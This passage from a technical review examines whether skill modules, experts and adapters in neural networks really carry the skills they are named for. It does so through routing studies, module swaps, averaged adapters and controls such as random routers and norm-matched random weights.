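Making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough to make its modules specialise. *RouterInterp* (2026) studies two much larger language models, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, by identifying the features of a token that predict whether the router will choose a given expert. If each expert had one subject, its features should form a single cluster. They formed about 11 on average in the layers examined, only slightly fewer than random groupings would give. This casts doubt on one-word names for experts, although evidence about when experts are active can't settle what they compute. The ablation of Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion, since most of the labelled groups of experts failed the test.

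Scale may both help and hinder specialisation. Larger modules have more room to learn several jobs, which weakened specialisation in Béna and Goodman's network. Larger models also have far more to learn, so capacity may be just as scarce relative to the task. But Mittal and colleagues found that learned routing got worse as the number of rules increased, and a general language model has to learn a great many rules.

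Standard training sometimes works against specialisation, which is why Wang and colleagues computed EMO's penalty for uneven use of experts over many documents at once. Falke and colleagues measured specialisation as the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. They found that balancing expert use over more documents at once allowed higher specialisation without leaving experts idle. In models with 9.6 billion parameters, it also improved predictions, especially on specialised text such as mathematics. In their small models, however, the loss on an ordinary mix of training text did not track specialisation, so developers who watch only that loss could miss poor specialisation.

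Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a one-layer MoE model can store each of a set of factual tasks in its own expert. But when they trained such models in the ordinary way, the routing was diffuse, with or without load balancing. Adding a loss that rewarded the router for sending each task to its assigned expert produced a much clearer match between tasks and experts, with about the same accuracy. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result in recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things. Different groups of neurons came to handle each one only when training penalised the information that the groups shared.

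Another way to encourage specialisation is to separate the experts' data before training. In *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, choosing the best expert for each prompt improved on the pooled baseline by 0.125 nats when the allocation was fixed in advance, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 when the model learned its own gates. The full method took seven times as much training compute for the same number of updates per adapter. *KALAVAI* (2026) combines language models trained separately on different domains. A trained router improved on the best single model by 7.7%, while weighting the models equally made the result 1.2% worse, as one would expect if the models differed.

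Supervising the router also does not guarantee that the experts will differ. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026), a study of walking robots, points out that a router trained on terrain labels will match those labels even if the experts all converge on the same function. In that study, swapping in random experts showed that the experts trained with labels did differ, while those trained without labels behaved as if they were interchangeable.

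## The case that differently labelled skill modules share one behaviour

The third view of the evidence is that a model may need a skill module but not the skill it is named for, because modules with different labels can produce the same useful behaviour. Ablation can't reveal this, so researchers have to swap the modules. They report that the model keeps the whole benefit after some swaps and loses all of it after others.

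### A search skill compiled from the wrong document

The clearest case of a shared behaviour comes from agents, language models that use tools such as a search engine to carry out tasks in several steps. Developers often give an agent a skill document that explains how to do one kind of task. Rereading the document at every step takes a lot of compute, so *LatentSkill* (2026) and similar methods compile each document into an adapter once and leave the text out of the prompt.

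Li and Chen tested whether compiled modules hold what their documents say. Their system, SKILL2STEER, leaves the weights of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, untouched. It works in three steps:

1. Qwen3-8B reads the document, followed by 16 extra tokens with learned vectors. The model's internal states at those 16 positions serve as a summary of the document at each of the 36 layers.
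2. A second network, the generator, turns the summary into two small matrices per layer.
3. While the agent works on a task, the system uses the matrices to shift the output $h$ of each layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, W^{\text{up}}\, \sigma(W^{\text{down}} h)$$

The matrix $W^{\text{down}}$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in $h$ to eight. The function $\sigma$ passes positive values and mostly blocks negative ones, and $W^{\text{up}}$ turns the eight results into an adjustment of 4,096 numbers. The constant $\alpha$ scales this adjustment. A compiled skill contains about 2.36 million numbers.

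Li and Chen trained only the generator and the extra tokens. In the first stage, the model had to reproduce or complete about 170,000 skill documents with access to the text only through the shifts. In the second, it had to imitate about 8,500 recorded sequences of expert actions, each paired with a skill document.

The agent had at most four steps to answer each question. At each step it could query a Wikipedia search engine or give its final answer, which counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The main comparison used 1,500 single-hop questions, which one lookup can answer, and some of the controls used a subset of 600. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

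| Shift added to the model | 1,500 questions | 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Right skill | 46.6 | 46.5 |
| Wrong skill, same domain | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| Wrong skill, another domain | 47.9 | |
| Average of nine skills | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Random shift of equal size, first draw | | 37.3 |
| Random shift of equal size, second draw | | 40.2 |

A document about a different kind of task worked at least as well as the one written for these questions. Random shifts did no better than no shift, so the improvement doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. Training the shifts therefore matters, but the choice of document doesn't seem to.

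The paper's headline gain of 9.6 points uses a third baseline, 37.0%, for the unmodified model. The 40.5% differs because it comes from the smaller set of questions. The 37.0% and the 38.5% are harder to reconcile because both cover the same 1,500 questions. The gaps are wider on individual datasets, with 50.6% against 56.4% on one of the three sources and 35.2% against 31.0% on another. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because the model always picked its most probable next token. Li and Chen note that the 38.5% comes from the same pipeline as their other runs, so the 37.0% presumably doesn't. That makes 38.5% the fairer baseline and 8.1 points the better estimate of the gain. On the subset of 600 questions, the gain is 6.0 points. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the comparison between right and wrong skills.

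### Whether the scores are really equivalent

Li and Chen write that their test "cannot reject equivalence" within two points between the averaged bundle and the matching skills. Read literally, that is weak evidence, because a test on ten questions would also fail to reject equivalence. Researchers usually support equivalence with two one-sided tests (TOST). They assume a true difference of two points or more, first in one direction and then in the other, and claim equivalence only if the data reject both assumptions.

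The paper mentions TOST, but its p-values seem to come from McNemar's test, which assumes no difference as its null hypothesis. The single-hop comparison has a difference of 0.53 points and a p-value of 0.4752. The paper marks the two as equivalent, but a p-value that large in TOST would not support equivalence.

The conclusion holds despite this confusion. If the p-value is from McNemar's test, exactly one of the two systems was correct on about 96 of the 1,500 questions. Only the averaged bundle was correct on about 52 of these, and only the other system on about 44. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.65 points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.6 points. The whole interval lies within two points of zero, as TOST requires at the usual 5% level. For questions that need several lookups, the same calculation gives an interval of about −1.1 to 1.5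 points.

Li and Chen report no equivalence test for the wrong documents, which matter more to the argument. They say the spread between the right document and the two wrong ones is smaller than the variation between runs, but the spread is 1.6 points and their one repeated run differed by only 0.3. Still, the document from another domain scored higher than the right one. If that comparison is about as noisy as the one with the averaged bundle, that document is very unlikely to be truly two points worse than the right one. The larger uncertainty is that another wrong document might do worse, since the paper gives a single score for each kind.

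### What the modules share

Without a shift, the model wrote an average of 2,238 characters per step and answered 30.5% of the questions before searching. With the right skill's shift, it wrote 45 characters per step and searched first on 99.9% of the questions. The share of invalid actions fell from 3.33% to 0.03%. Li and Chen conclude that the shift supplies a way of acting (searching, then answering briefly) but no extra knowledge. They don't report the same statistics for the wrong documents, so we can only infer from the scores that those shifts produce the same habit.

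The habit seems to set in abruptly, not gradually, as the shift gets stronger. At a quarter or half of the trained strength, the model kept writing at length and scored 37.5% and 34.1%, no better than with no shift. At one and a half times the trained strength, it scored 22.2%.

This makes the result for the averaged bundle more informative than it first appears. Suppose that module $i$ consists of a part $c$ that all nine modules have in common and a part $d_i$ of its own. Their average is

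$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(c + d_i) = c + \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} d_i$$

so the common part keeps its full strength while each skill's own part shrinks to a ninth. If the search habit were in the separate parts, the averaged bundle would apply it far below the strength at which it appears. The bundle worked about as well as the matching skills, so most of the habit is probably in $c$. The calculation is a simplification, because each shift includes the function $\sigma$ and Li and Chen averaged the two matrices separately. Separate averaging works only if the eight intermediate numbers play corresponding roles in all nine modules. Two modules could compute the same shift with those numbers in a different order, and their average would be a jumble.

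The roles probably correspond here because one generator produced all nine modules, but this also limits how far the results generalise to other skill modules. Li and Chen explain that the second stage of training rewarded the right actions, so the generator could learn to turn almost any skill document into the same behaviour. They found the same pattern with compiled LoRA adapters. An average of several adapters matched the separate adapters on single-hop questions, and an adapter made from the wrong document did no harm.

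The adapters that *LatentSkill*'s generator produces are very similar. Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared 20 of them and found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between the weight changes for different skills, where 1 would mean the same direction. After they subtracted the average adapter from each, only 11.6% of the total squared size was left. The adapters still differ by skill, since a small network that they trained to match adapters with documents picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. However, a task may never use these differences.

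Some tasks need the shared habit only briefly. On questions that take several lookups, keeping SKILL2STEER's shift on throughout raised accuracy only from 25.2% to 25.7%. Removing the shift after the first step raised it to 30.0%, because the model still began with a search but could then reason at length. The averaged bundle scored 30.2% on the same schedule.

### Earlier results on averaged modules

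Researchers had found before that it can matter surprisingly little which skill modules a task uses. Polytropon, the model in which Ponti and colleagues learn a table that assigns skills to tasks, builds the module for a task by averaging the weights of the skills assigned to it. They trained it on 120 language tasks and then adapted it to 20 new ones with a few examples of each. The average scores depended on who drew up the table:

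| Assignment of modules to tasks | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Learned during training | 56.9 |
| One module for all tasks | 53.9 |
| A separate module for every training task | 49.4 |
| By hand, one module for each of four task types | 43.0 |

The four types were question answering, text generation, classification and everything else. People often give modules names like these, but dividing the work by them did worse than not dividing it at all. However, the experiment only tested using these types to divide up training, not whether the trained "classification" module could have replaced the question-answering one.

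*Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022) came closer to a substitution test. It extends Polytropon by letting a task mix the modules in different proportions for different blocks of their weights. Ponti and colleagues had said that Polytropon succeeded partly because it could recombine suitable modules for new tasks. To check this, the later paper discarded the learned assignment after training, averaged all the modules into one and fine-tuned the average on each new task. Polytropon scored 67.8% this way and 68.0% with its assignment intact, while the extended version scored 69.1% either way.

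The learned assignment did matter during training. When the researchers instead assigned modules to training examples at random and averaged them afterwards, the result was about the same as for a single ordinary adapter, 66.0%. They argue that a learned assignment reduces conflict between tasks during training, which gives a better starting point for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also hide real differences between modules, because the averaged module can relearn whatever the averaging destroyed. Without further training, the averages of the two versions scored only 46.0% and 48.0% on unseen tasks, compared with 56.5% for a single shared adapter and 43.2% for the base model alone. Those modules were evidently not interchangeable. With a larger base model already trained to follow instructions, the averages scored 62.1% and 63.5%, slightly better than the single adapter's 61.2%. Li and Chen's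 averaged bundle is stronger evidence of a shared behaviour than the fine-tuned averages, because it worked without fine-tuning.

Merging in other adapters can improve performance even when those adapters contain no skill. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 LoRA adapters that users had published for one of Meta's Llama models. For each of 62 tasks, they trained a new adapter on 100 examples and merged it with published ones, using the same examples to tune the proportions. The new adapter alone averaged 65.7%. Merging it with the 30 published adapters that did best on the task raised the average to 67.5%, but replacing the contents of those 30 with random numbers of matched size gave 67.2%.

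Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra adapters act as regularisation, keeping the merged model from fitting its few examples too closely. In Li and Chen's experiment, the random shifts rule out that explanation. Adapters for closely related tasks did help more than random ones, but the benefit shrank to the level of random adapters as the researchers left out more of the closest matches.

### Separately trained adapters for coding skills

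It is not so surprising that modules share a habit if one generator makes them all. In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 21 software-engineering skills, such as setting up automated builds on GitLab or writing tests before code. For each skill, a model read the skill document and wrote example requests with suitable responses. The adapter then learned to give those responses without the document. The base model was Qwen3.6-27B, and each skill had ten tasks that a program could check.

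In Zhang and Qi's mismatch experiment, the model passed 46.7% of the tasks with the right adapter, 36.7% with the adapter for the most similar other skill, and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar one. They present this small drop as a sign of robustness, since the wrong adapter still beat having no adapter. A test of the labels has to compare the drop with the right adapter's full gain over no adapter.

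The no-adapter rate follows from their results for individual skills. The right adapter beat no adapter on nine of the 21 skills, and on those nine it passed 42 of 90 tasks, which is 46.7%. The same nine skills also reproduce the rate that Zhang and Qi give for putting the full skill document in the prompt, 32 of 90 or 35.6%. It is therefore almost certain that these were the tasks in the experiment:

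| Adapter | Tasks passed out of 90 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right skill | 42 | 46.7% |
| Most similar wrong skill | 33 | 36.7% |
| Least similar wrong skill | 32 | 35.6% |
| None | 25 | 27.8% |

The right adapter solved 17 more tasks than the base model, and nine or ten of those depended on using the right adapter. A little over half of the gain is therefore specific to the label, while the rest occurred even with the least similar adapter. Putting a mismatched skill document in the prompt did not produce this general gain, since the pass rate was 28.9% or 27.8%, practically the same as with no document. Perhaps every adapter learned some general way of working from its training responses, which all had the same format of short steps followed by checks.

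These proportions are rough because they come from only 90 tasks, and because Zhang and Qi seem to have chosen the nine skills on the grounds that the right adapter had helped on them. That choice favours skills on which the right adapter did well by chance or the base model did badly by chance, so it exaggerates both the label-specific part of the gain and the shared part. On the other 12 skills, the right adapters passed 23 of 120 tasks and the base model passed 34. Over all 21 skills, the right adapters passed only six more of the 210 tasks than the base model did.

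Zhang and Qi also trained one adapter on pooled examples from several skills, and it did worse than the separate adapters on all six skills they compared. On GitLab builds, for instance, it passed three of ten tasks, while the skill's own adapter passed seven and the base model passed five. Li and Chen's averaged bundle, by contrast, lost no performance. The difference is probably mostly due to the tasks, because a build configuration has to contain particular commands in a particular format, while the single-hop questions all call for the same two actions.

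### Conventions that cannot be guessed

The effect of the task is easiest to see when a skill includes arbitrary conventions. Docker is a tool for running programs in isolated containers. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues tested an adapter that turns a command for starting a container into the equivalent configuration file. The reference files follow conventions that the command doesn't reveal, such as a fixed project name. With this adapter, the model reproduced 59.5% of the files exactly. It reproduced none without an adapter, and none with an adapter for a related task, writing the files from which Docker builds containers. On a score that gives credit for partly correct files, the wrong adapter made the model do worse than it did with no adapter (0.079 against 0.186).

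Most of their comparisons are less direct, because the researchers were studying whether an adapter's skill can be put back into words. An AI agent ran the model with and without an adapter, compared the results and wrote a skill document. The researchers then gave the document to the base model without an adapter. In the control condition, the agent examined an adapter for a different task. The scores below (in percentages) therefore depend on what the agent could learn from an adapter or work out for itself.

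| Task | Document from the right adapter | Document from a wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Docker configuration files | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule | 87.3 | 64.5 |
| Calculating fees | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 58.1 | 52.1 |
| Writing in a house format | 90.8 | 89.3 |

Only the differences for the Docker files and the support tickets are clearly larger than chance. In the household game, a player has to, for example, find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf, and a capable writer can produce decent advice for that without seeing the right adapter. When the researchers let the agent revise its advice over several rounds according to how many games the model won, it did as well with no adapter, at 67.3% against 65.3%. The agent could also learn the house format from other clues, including the feedback on its drafts. A small difference in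 this table therefore doesn't mean that the right adapter lacked the skill.

Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues also separated guessable from arbitrary content within a single task. They trained two adapters on the same expert games, but added a different pointless step to each adapter's copy. Adapter A learned to check the inventory just before the winning move, and adapter B learned to look around just after first picking something up. The table gives the percentage of 134 new games the model won, and the percentage it won while following each rule.

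| Adapter | Games won | Won while following rule A | Won while following rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.6 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| B | 85.1 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
| None | 26.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Either adapter can replace the other with little loss in games won, but neither can replace the other at all when judged by the rules. Both contain the same knowledge of how to play, and each also contains a rule found nowhere else.

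Replacing a module can therefore reveal its distinct content only when the task requires something that neither the base model nor the replacement can supply. The single-hop questions don't meet this condition if they require only a search followed by a short answer, since any of the compiled skills can trigger that. The Docker files meet it because their conventions are in neither the base model nor the neighbouring adapter. The coding tasks fall in between. Li and Chen acknowledge a similar limit, noting that they tested one family of tasks on one model and that skills that differ in factual content might depend more on the document.

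Putting the documents in the prompt is an easy way to check whether a task can reveal such content before anyone swaps modules. If the right document barely helps the base model, a module that had stored all of it might not help either. On Zhang and Qi's nine skills, the model solved seven more tasks with the right document than with no document, but at most one more with wrong documents, so the content of the skill does matter for those tasks. It matters little for Li and Chen's single-hop questions, where the model scored 38.9% with the right document in the prompt, against the 37.0% that their main results give for the unmodified model. On questions that need several lookups, the document raised the score from 21.5% to 29.0%. Those questions would better test whether a compiled skill contains the information in its document, but Li and Chen tried the wrong documents only on single-hop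 questions.

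## Does a drop in performance show that the named skill was lost?

A large drop in performance is the most persuasive result that an ablation or a swap can give, but it doesn't prove that the module carries the skill it is named for. Suppose a model solves 80% of logic problems, but only 40% after someone replaces its "logic" module with another one. The swap may have disturbed the network in general. The new module may handle logic well but pass on its results in a form that the next layer can't use, or it may be worse at everything. Any of these could explain the drop to 40%, so each needs its own control.

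### Random routers in an image network

In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) introduced V-MoE, an image classifier that splits a picture into small patches and treats each as a token. In the version they tested, every second layer has 32 experts and a router that sends each patch to two of them. After training, they made one router at a time pick experts at random and measured how often the model's top guess was a correct label.

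With 32 experts there are 496 possible pairs, so a random router misses both of the right experts for about 88% of patches. Randomising one router at a time still had little effect in most layers. The exceptions were layer 9 and the last two expert layers, 21 and 23, with the worst damage in layer 21. Randomising several routers together, from the lowest expert layer upwards, reduced performance quickly, and a long enough run of random layers caused severe damage.

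A change in the gate weights might have caused some of the drop under a random router. In V-MoE's late layers, the trained router gives nearly all of the weight to one expert, and a random router probably won't. Riquelme and colleagues therefore also shuffled the trained router's gate weights among the experts, which keeps the sizes of the weights the same, and performance fell further than with the random router. So unfamiliar gate weights don't explain the damage. Shuffling may have done more harm because it gave nearly all of the weight to one wrong expert.

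The tolerance of the early layers is harder to interpret. The experts there may be nearly interchangeable, or the layers may add so little to each patch that using the wrong expert hardly matters. The tolerance may also come from training, because a little noise added to the routers' scores changed about 15% of the routing decisions in early layers and only 2–3% in deeper ones. The early layers were therefore trained far more often with the wrong expert.

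The experiment shows that the model's accuracy depends on how the late routers assign patches to experts. It doesn't show what any expert does, because a random router sends all kinds of patches to every expert. Layer 21 might have divided the patches by animal, by colour or by some arbitrary rule learned in training. Under any of these rules, random routing would send most patches to experts that had never learned to process them, and accuracy would fall. Randomising the routes again at inference would presumably also harm the models that Fan and colleagues trained with fixed random routers, although that training gives no reason to name their experts after subjects.

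Riquelme and colleagues found that particular experts in the last few layers receive most of their patches from small groups of image classes, while in the first few layers the choice of expert depends partly on where a patch lies in the picture. This shows which patches the experts receive, but the random-router test doesn't show that disrupting this specialisation caused the drop in performance. A more specific test would swap two late experts, say one that mostly receives dogs and one that mostly receives vehicles. If they carry the skills they are named for, errors should rise for dogs and vehicles but not for furniture. If errors rise equally for all classes, the swap has caused a general disruption.

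The random routers were a good guide to where routing matters. Based on this result, the researchers trained a model with experts in only the last two of these layers. On their main test, a model without experts scored 53.4% and the model with experts in every second layer scored 57.6%. The new model scored 56.8%, so it got about four fifths of the benefit with only two layers of experts.

### Connections that no longer fit

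A module can have exactly the right function and still fail in its new place. Suppose that an encoder turns its input into a list of numbers $h$, and that a decoder computes the answer $Dh$. A second network may learn the same function but keep the numbers in a different order. Its encoder outputs $Ph$, where $P$ is the matrix that reorders the list, and its decoder has learned to undo the reordering:

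$$(DP^{-1})(Ph) = Dh$$

Both networks give the same answer to every question. But if a researcher connects the second encoder to the first decoder, the output is $DPh$, which is usually wrong. With $h = (2, 1)$ and $D = (3, -1)$, for example, either intact network outputs $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$, while the mixed network outputs $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 1$. Performance would drop even though the second encoder has everything the first one has.

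In *LegoNN*, Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in translation and speech recognition, where an encoder processes the foreign text or the audio and a decoder writes the output. They wanted to reuse a trained decoder in other systems. That doesn't work in an ordinary system, because the meaning of each number in the encoder's output can change with the random seed (the starting point of training), even if the task, data and architecture stay the same.

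Their solution is to fix the meaning of the connection in advance. For each position $t$ in its input, a LegoNN encoder must output a probability distribution $P_t$ over a vocabulary that the designer has chosen, such as speech sounds or fragments of words. The usual loss trains the decoder to predict the next token of the output. A second loss, called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), trains the encoder to produce the target sequence by itself:

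$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{Z} \prod_{t} P_t(z_t)$$

The sum is over every way $Z$ of lining up the target with the input positions, because nobody has marked which moment of the audio belongs to which sound. If the target is the two letters "no" and the input has three positions, then "n, n, o" and "n, o, o" both count as correct. (The full method also has a blank symbol, which adds further alignments.)

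Dalmia and colleagues tested modules by exchanging them between models that had started from different random seeds, and between models with different architectures. The LegoNN models still worked after these swaps. A decoder from a German–English translation system also worked, without further training, in a Romanian–English system and in a recogniser for English speech, where it matched or beat systems trained as a whole. The researchers also assembled a speech recogniser from three modules, each trained in a different system on a different dataset, with almost no loss in performance.

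Without the CTC loss, the encoder still output a probability for every item in the vocabulary, but its modules were no longer reusable. The decoder's loss doesn't require the probability labelled "n" to represent that letter, so it can come to represent something else during training.

A fixed interface makes a failed swap much easier to interpret, because a researcher can compare the encoder's output with the correct words before the decoder processes it. If the encoder outputs the wrong words, it lacks the skill. If its words are right but the final answer is wrong, the fault lies in the decoder or in the connection between them. In an ordinary network, both cases look like the same drop in the final score. Even in LegoNN, the interface involves more than the vocabulary. The decoder also needs input of a certain length, so a separate unit has to adjust the length.

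Few experts or adapters have an interface that people can read, but a researcher can still run a positive control by swapping in a module with the same label from another training run. If the other run's "logic" module fails as badly as its "social" module, the failure isn't evidence about logic. Incompatibility should be less of a problem for adapters trained on the same frozen model, and for experts in the same layer, because they learned to read and write the same vectors.

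A mistake in a model's interface can cause large errors. Roy, Tripura and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems built on heterogeneous scientific interfaces*, found that they had scaled the coordinates inconsistently for one of the models in their comparison. When they corrected the scaling without changing any weights in the model's core, its error on a fluid-flow task fell from 59.2% to 2.2%.

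### Shuffled regions and frozen phases

A network can also fail even when all its modules are intact and compatible, if an intervention breaks the pairing between a module and its usual input. Willems and colleagues shuffled a network's six modules among the regions of an image. Their experiment is useful here because they also applied three other overrides to the same trained model.

Each module in that network, SyncNet, has a content state $h_k$, which contains what it has worked out so far, and a phase $z_k$, a vector of length one that controls communication. Module $k$ receives

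$$r_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \neq k} m_j \langle z_j, z_k \rangle$$

where $m_j$ is the message from module $j$, $M$ is the number of modules that process the image, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. If two phases point the same way, the message arrives at full strength. If they are at right angles, it doesn't arrive at all, and if they point in opposite directions, its sign is reversed. The phases change over eight internal steps. A seventh module, the head, never receives the image and has to answer the question from the messages of the others.

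The intact model answers 91.9% of questions correctly on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about simple coloured shapes. It scores 72.9% on SQOOP, a set of questions about whether one object is above, below or beside another, tested on object pairs that never occurred in training. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Override | What changes | Sort-of-CLEVR | SQOOP |
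|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Phases keep their starting values | −42.7 ± 25.4 | −22.8 ± 2.7 |
| Zero | All phases are the same | −41.9 ± 25.9 | −24.2 ± 3.6 |
| Shuffle phase | Modules exchange starting phases but keep their regions | −5.6 ± 10.0 | −1.9 ± 1.8 |
| Shuffle binding | Modules exchange regions, and each phase moves with its region | −31.9 ± 3.7 | −23.2 ± 2.4 |

Setting the phases to zero measures the value of selective communication, because every module then receives a plain average of the others' messages. Freezing the phases keeps their initial differences and removes only their movement. It did as much damage as zeroing, so the initial differences gave no benefit on their own. The comparison is imperfect because zeroing also fixes the head's phase, while freezing doesn't. Shuffling the phases had little effect, so it hardly matters which module starts with which phase.

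Shuffling the phases is also a good control for shuffling the bindings. Both overrides permute something among the modules just before communication begins, so the much larger loss from shuffling the bindings can't come merely from permuting phases. It comes from giving each module a region that usually goes to another. But every module keeps its learned weights. The module that usually processes the top left may still be as good as ever at comparing shapes there, and fail because it never learned to compare them elsewhere. A label such as "shape comparison" could therefore be accurate for all six modules, and this override would still reduce the model to guessing on SQOOP.

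Willems and colleagues write that freezing and zeroing reduce the model's accuracy on Sort-of-CLEVR to 49.4%, the score of a model that gets the question without the picture. This is true of the average, but the standard deviation is about 25 points, so some runs must have scored far above that level and others far below it. In the low-scoring runs, the override caused the head to give wrong answers more often than a model with no picture would. The SQOOP results vary much less.

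When the researchers trained a new version that computes its phases directly from the modules' content, it scored 90.7% and 70.2%, about as well as the original given the variation between runs. Another new version, in which all modules share one set of recurrent weights, scored 90.7% and 67.0%. So the drop of more than 40 points after freezing shows how much this trained model depends on moving phases, but the task can be done without them. Similarly, removing a labelled module can ruin the performance of a network that could have learned the skill without it.

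### Better and worse versions of one skill

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic-Probe Governance for Skill Updates in Compositional Robot Policies*, swapped modules with the same label, whereas in the substitution tests so far the replacement had a different label or a different place in the network. Four modules, called reach, grasp, lift and place, control a simulated two-armed robot one after another as it tries to put a peg into a hole. The researchers trained each module four times, changing only the random seed.

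The researchers first let each of the 16 modules control the robot alone for a whole attempt. One version of the reach module succeeded in 86.7% of 30 attempts, and no other module succeeded in more than 26.7%. Half of the modules succeeded at most once. The researchers then combined every version of reach with the other three modules from every training run. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with the four runs lettered A to D.

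| Grasp, lift and place from | Reach A | Reach B | Reach C | Reach D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 13.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Run B | 40.0 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| Run C | 3.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| Run D | 16.7 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| None (reach module alone) | 6.7 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 |

Replacing reach D with another version in run D lowers success by 20 to 37 points. All four versions have the same name and training procedure, so the drop reflects a difference in competence. The columns rank in the same order by average success as the modules do by their success alone. If the replacement had been a module called "grasp", the same drop would have looked like excellent evidence that the two modules have different skills.

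Mismatched connections could also have caused a drop, since the modules come from different runs. But putting reach D into the other three runs raised success by 37 to 60 points, which would be strange if mixing runs were itself harmful. Qin and colleagues also swapped the grasp, lift and place modules, none of which was good in any run. Average success for each replacement varied by at most 10 points, compared with 57 for reach. On an easier task, picking up one object, every module succeeded every time, so there was no difference in quality for a swap to reveal.

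Averaging would have hidden these effects. The mean success rate is 28.3% over the four unmixed runs and 32.5% over the 12 mixed ones, a difference well within chance. Mixing adds the good module to a combination as often as it removes it, so the gains and losses cancel. Someone who assigned versions at random and looked only at the mean could have concluded that the modules were interchangeable.

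The results also cast doubt on the best module's name. Reach D completes the whole task alone in 86.7% of attempts, but only in 50.0% when the other three modules from its own run take over after it. The gap is too large to be chance, even with 30 attempts each. The module evidently learned much more than reaching, and switching to the others lowers the success rate. If success collapsed when Reach D was removed, that would show that the robot needs the module, but not that the robot had lost its ability to reach.

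Competence can be separated from identity if the modules can be tried on more than one task. Suppose a "logic" module scores 80% on logic and 70% on social reasoning, while a "social" module scores 50% and 40%. Replacing the logic module on logic problems costs 30 points, but the logic module is simply better at both. The comparison to make is

$$(A[\text{logic},\text{logic}] + A[\text{social},\text{social}]) - (A[\text{logic},\text{social}] + A[\text{social},\text{logic}])$$

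where the first word in each bracket is the task and the second is the module. In this example it is $(80 + 40) - (50 + 70) = 0$, so the labels count for nothing. If each module scored 80% on its own task and 50% on the other, the result would be 60. The calculation assumes that a better module adds about the same number of points on every task, which is only roughly true near 0% or 100%. Swapping all the modules by permutation has the same advantage, because every module stays in use exactly once, while replacing a single module may exchange a good one for a bad one.

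### Forcing one task through another task's experts

Roy and colleagues combined several of these controls in one model. Their network, GEODE, predicts physical fields, such as the pressure at every point of a fluid. It learned three tasks together: the flow in a box with a moving lid, the dose of cosmic radiation around the globe, and the stress in a metal specimen. All three tasks share one library of experts, arranged in three layers of eight. Every expert runs on every input, and a gate sets how much weight each one gets. In the first layer, the gate favours a different expert for each task, while in the other two it favours the same experts for all three tasks.

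The researchers overrode the gate at inference so that only one expert per layer contributed. This was either the expert the gate normally weights most for the task being tested or the one it weights most for another task. Because the tasks have the same top-weighted experts in the deeper layers, the two conditions differ only in the first layer. The table gives the median error in percent. Its last column gives the error from predicting the average field for every input.

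| Task | Normal gate | Own top experts only | Another task's top experts | Average field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow in a box | 0.755 | 0.722 | 88.3 and 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Radiation dose | 0.031 | 0.441 | 1.41 and 1.54 | 1.79 |
| Stress in metal | 0.399 | 1.44 | 16.1 and 21.8 | 20.1 |

A comparison with the normal gate would exaggerate the effect of using the wrong experts. For the radiation dose, cutting the mixture down to one expert per layer multiplies the error by 14 even with the task's own top experts. The column with those experts is therefore the fair baseline. Compared with it, using another task's experts multiplies the error by roughly 3 for radiation, 11 to 15 for stress and 100 to 120 for the flow.

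The last column shows that with the wrong first-layer expert, the predictions for radiation and stress are about as poor as simply predicting the average field, and those for the flow are a good deal worse. The network has lost nearly all its accuracy, which is more than the loss of one skill among several would explain. The deeper layers had probably adapted during training to the output of a particular first-layer expert. If so, part of the drop comes from a mismatch between layers, in addition to any loss of the skill itself.

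GEODE's design suggests one more explanation. Each of the eight experts in a layer uses a different wavelet, a short wave shape for separating the coarse and fine detail of a field, and these shapes are fixed before training. A certain wavelet might suit a certain task whatever the expert has learned. To check this, the researchers built a norm-matched random library. They replaced each block of expert weights $W$ with random numbers $G$, rescaled to the same overall size:

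$$\tilde{W} = G\,\frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

The norm $\lVert W \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the random library, every forced route was inaccurate, the errors differed by at most 25%, and no task did noticeably better on its own route. The advantage of a task's own experts therefore depends on what they learned and doesn't follow from the wavelets alone. This control is somewhat insensitive, though, because a route has little room to stand out when all the predictions are poor.

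Even so, the experts don't have fixed roles. When the model learned the flow task again through a new interface and a new gate, it used a different expert in every layer, and its error was 1.2 to 1.4 times the original in four runs. Replacing one of the original experts had multiplied the error a hundredfold, yet a different expert could do the same job. Calling the original "the flow expert" because of that drop would therefore describe only one of several arrangements that work.

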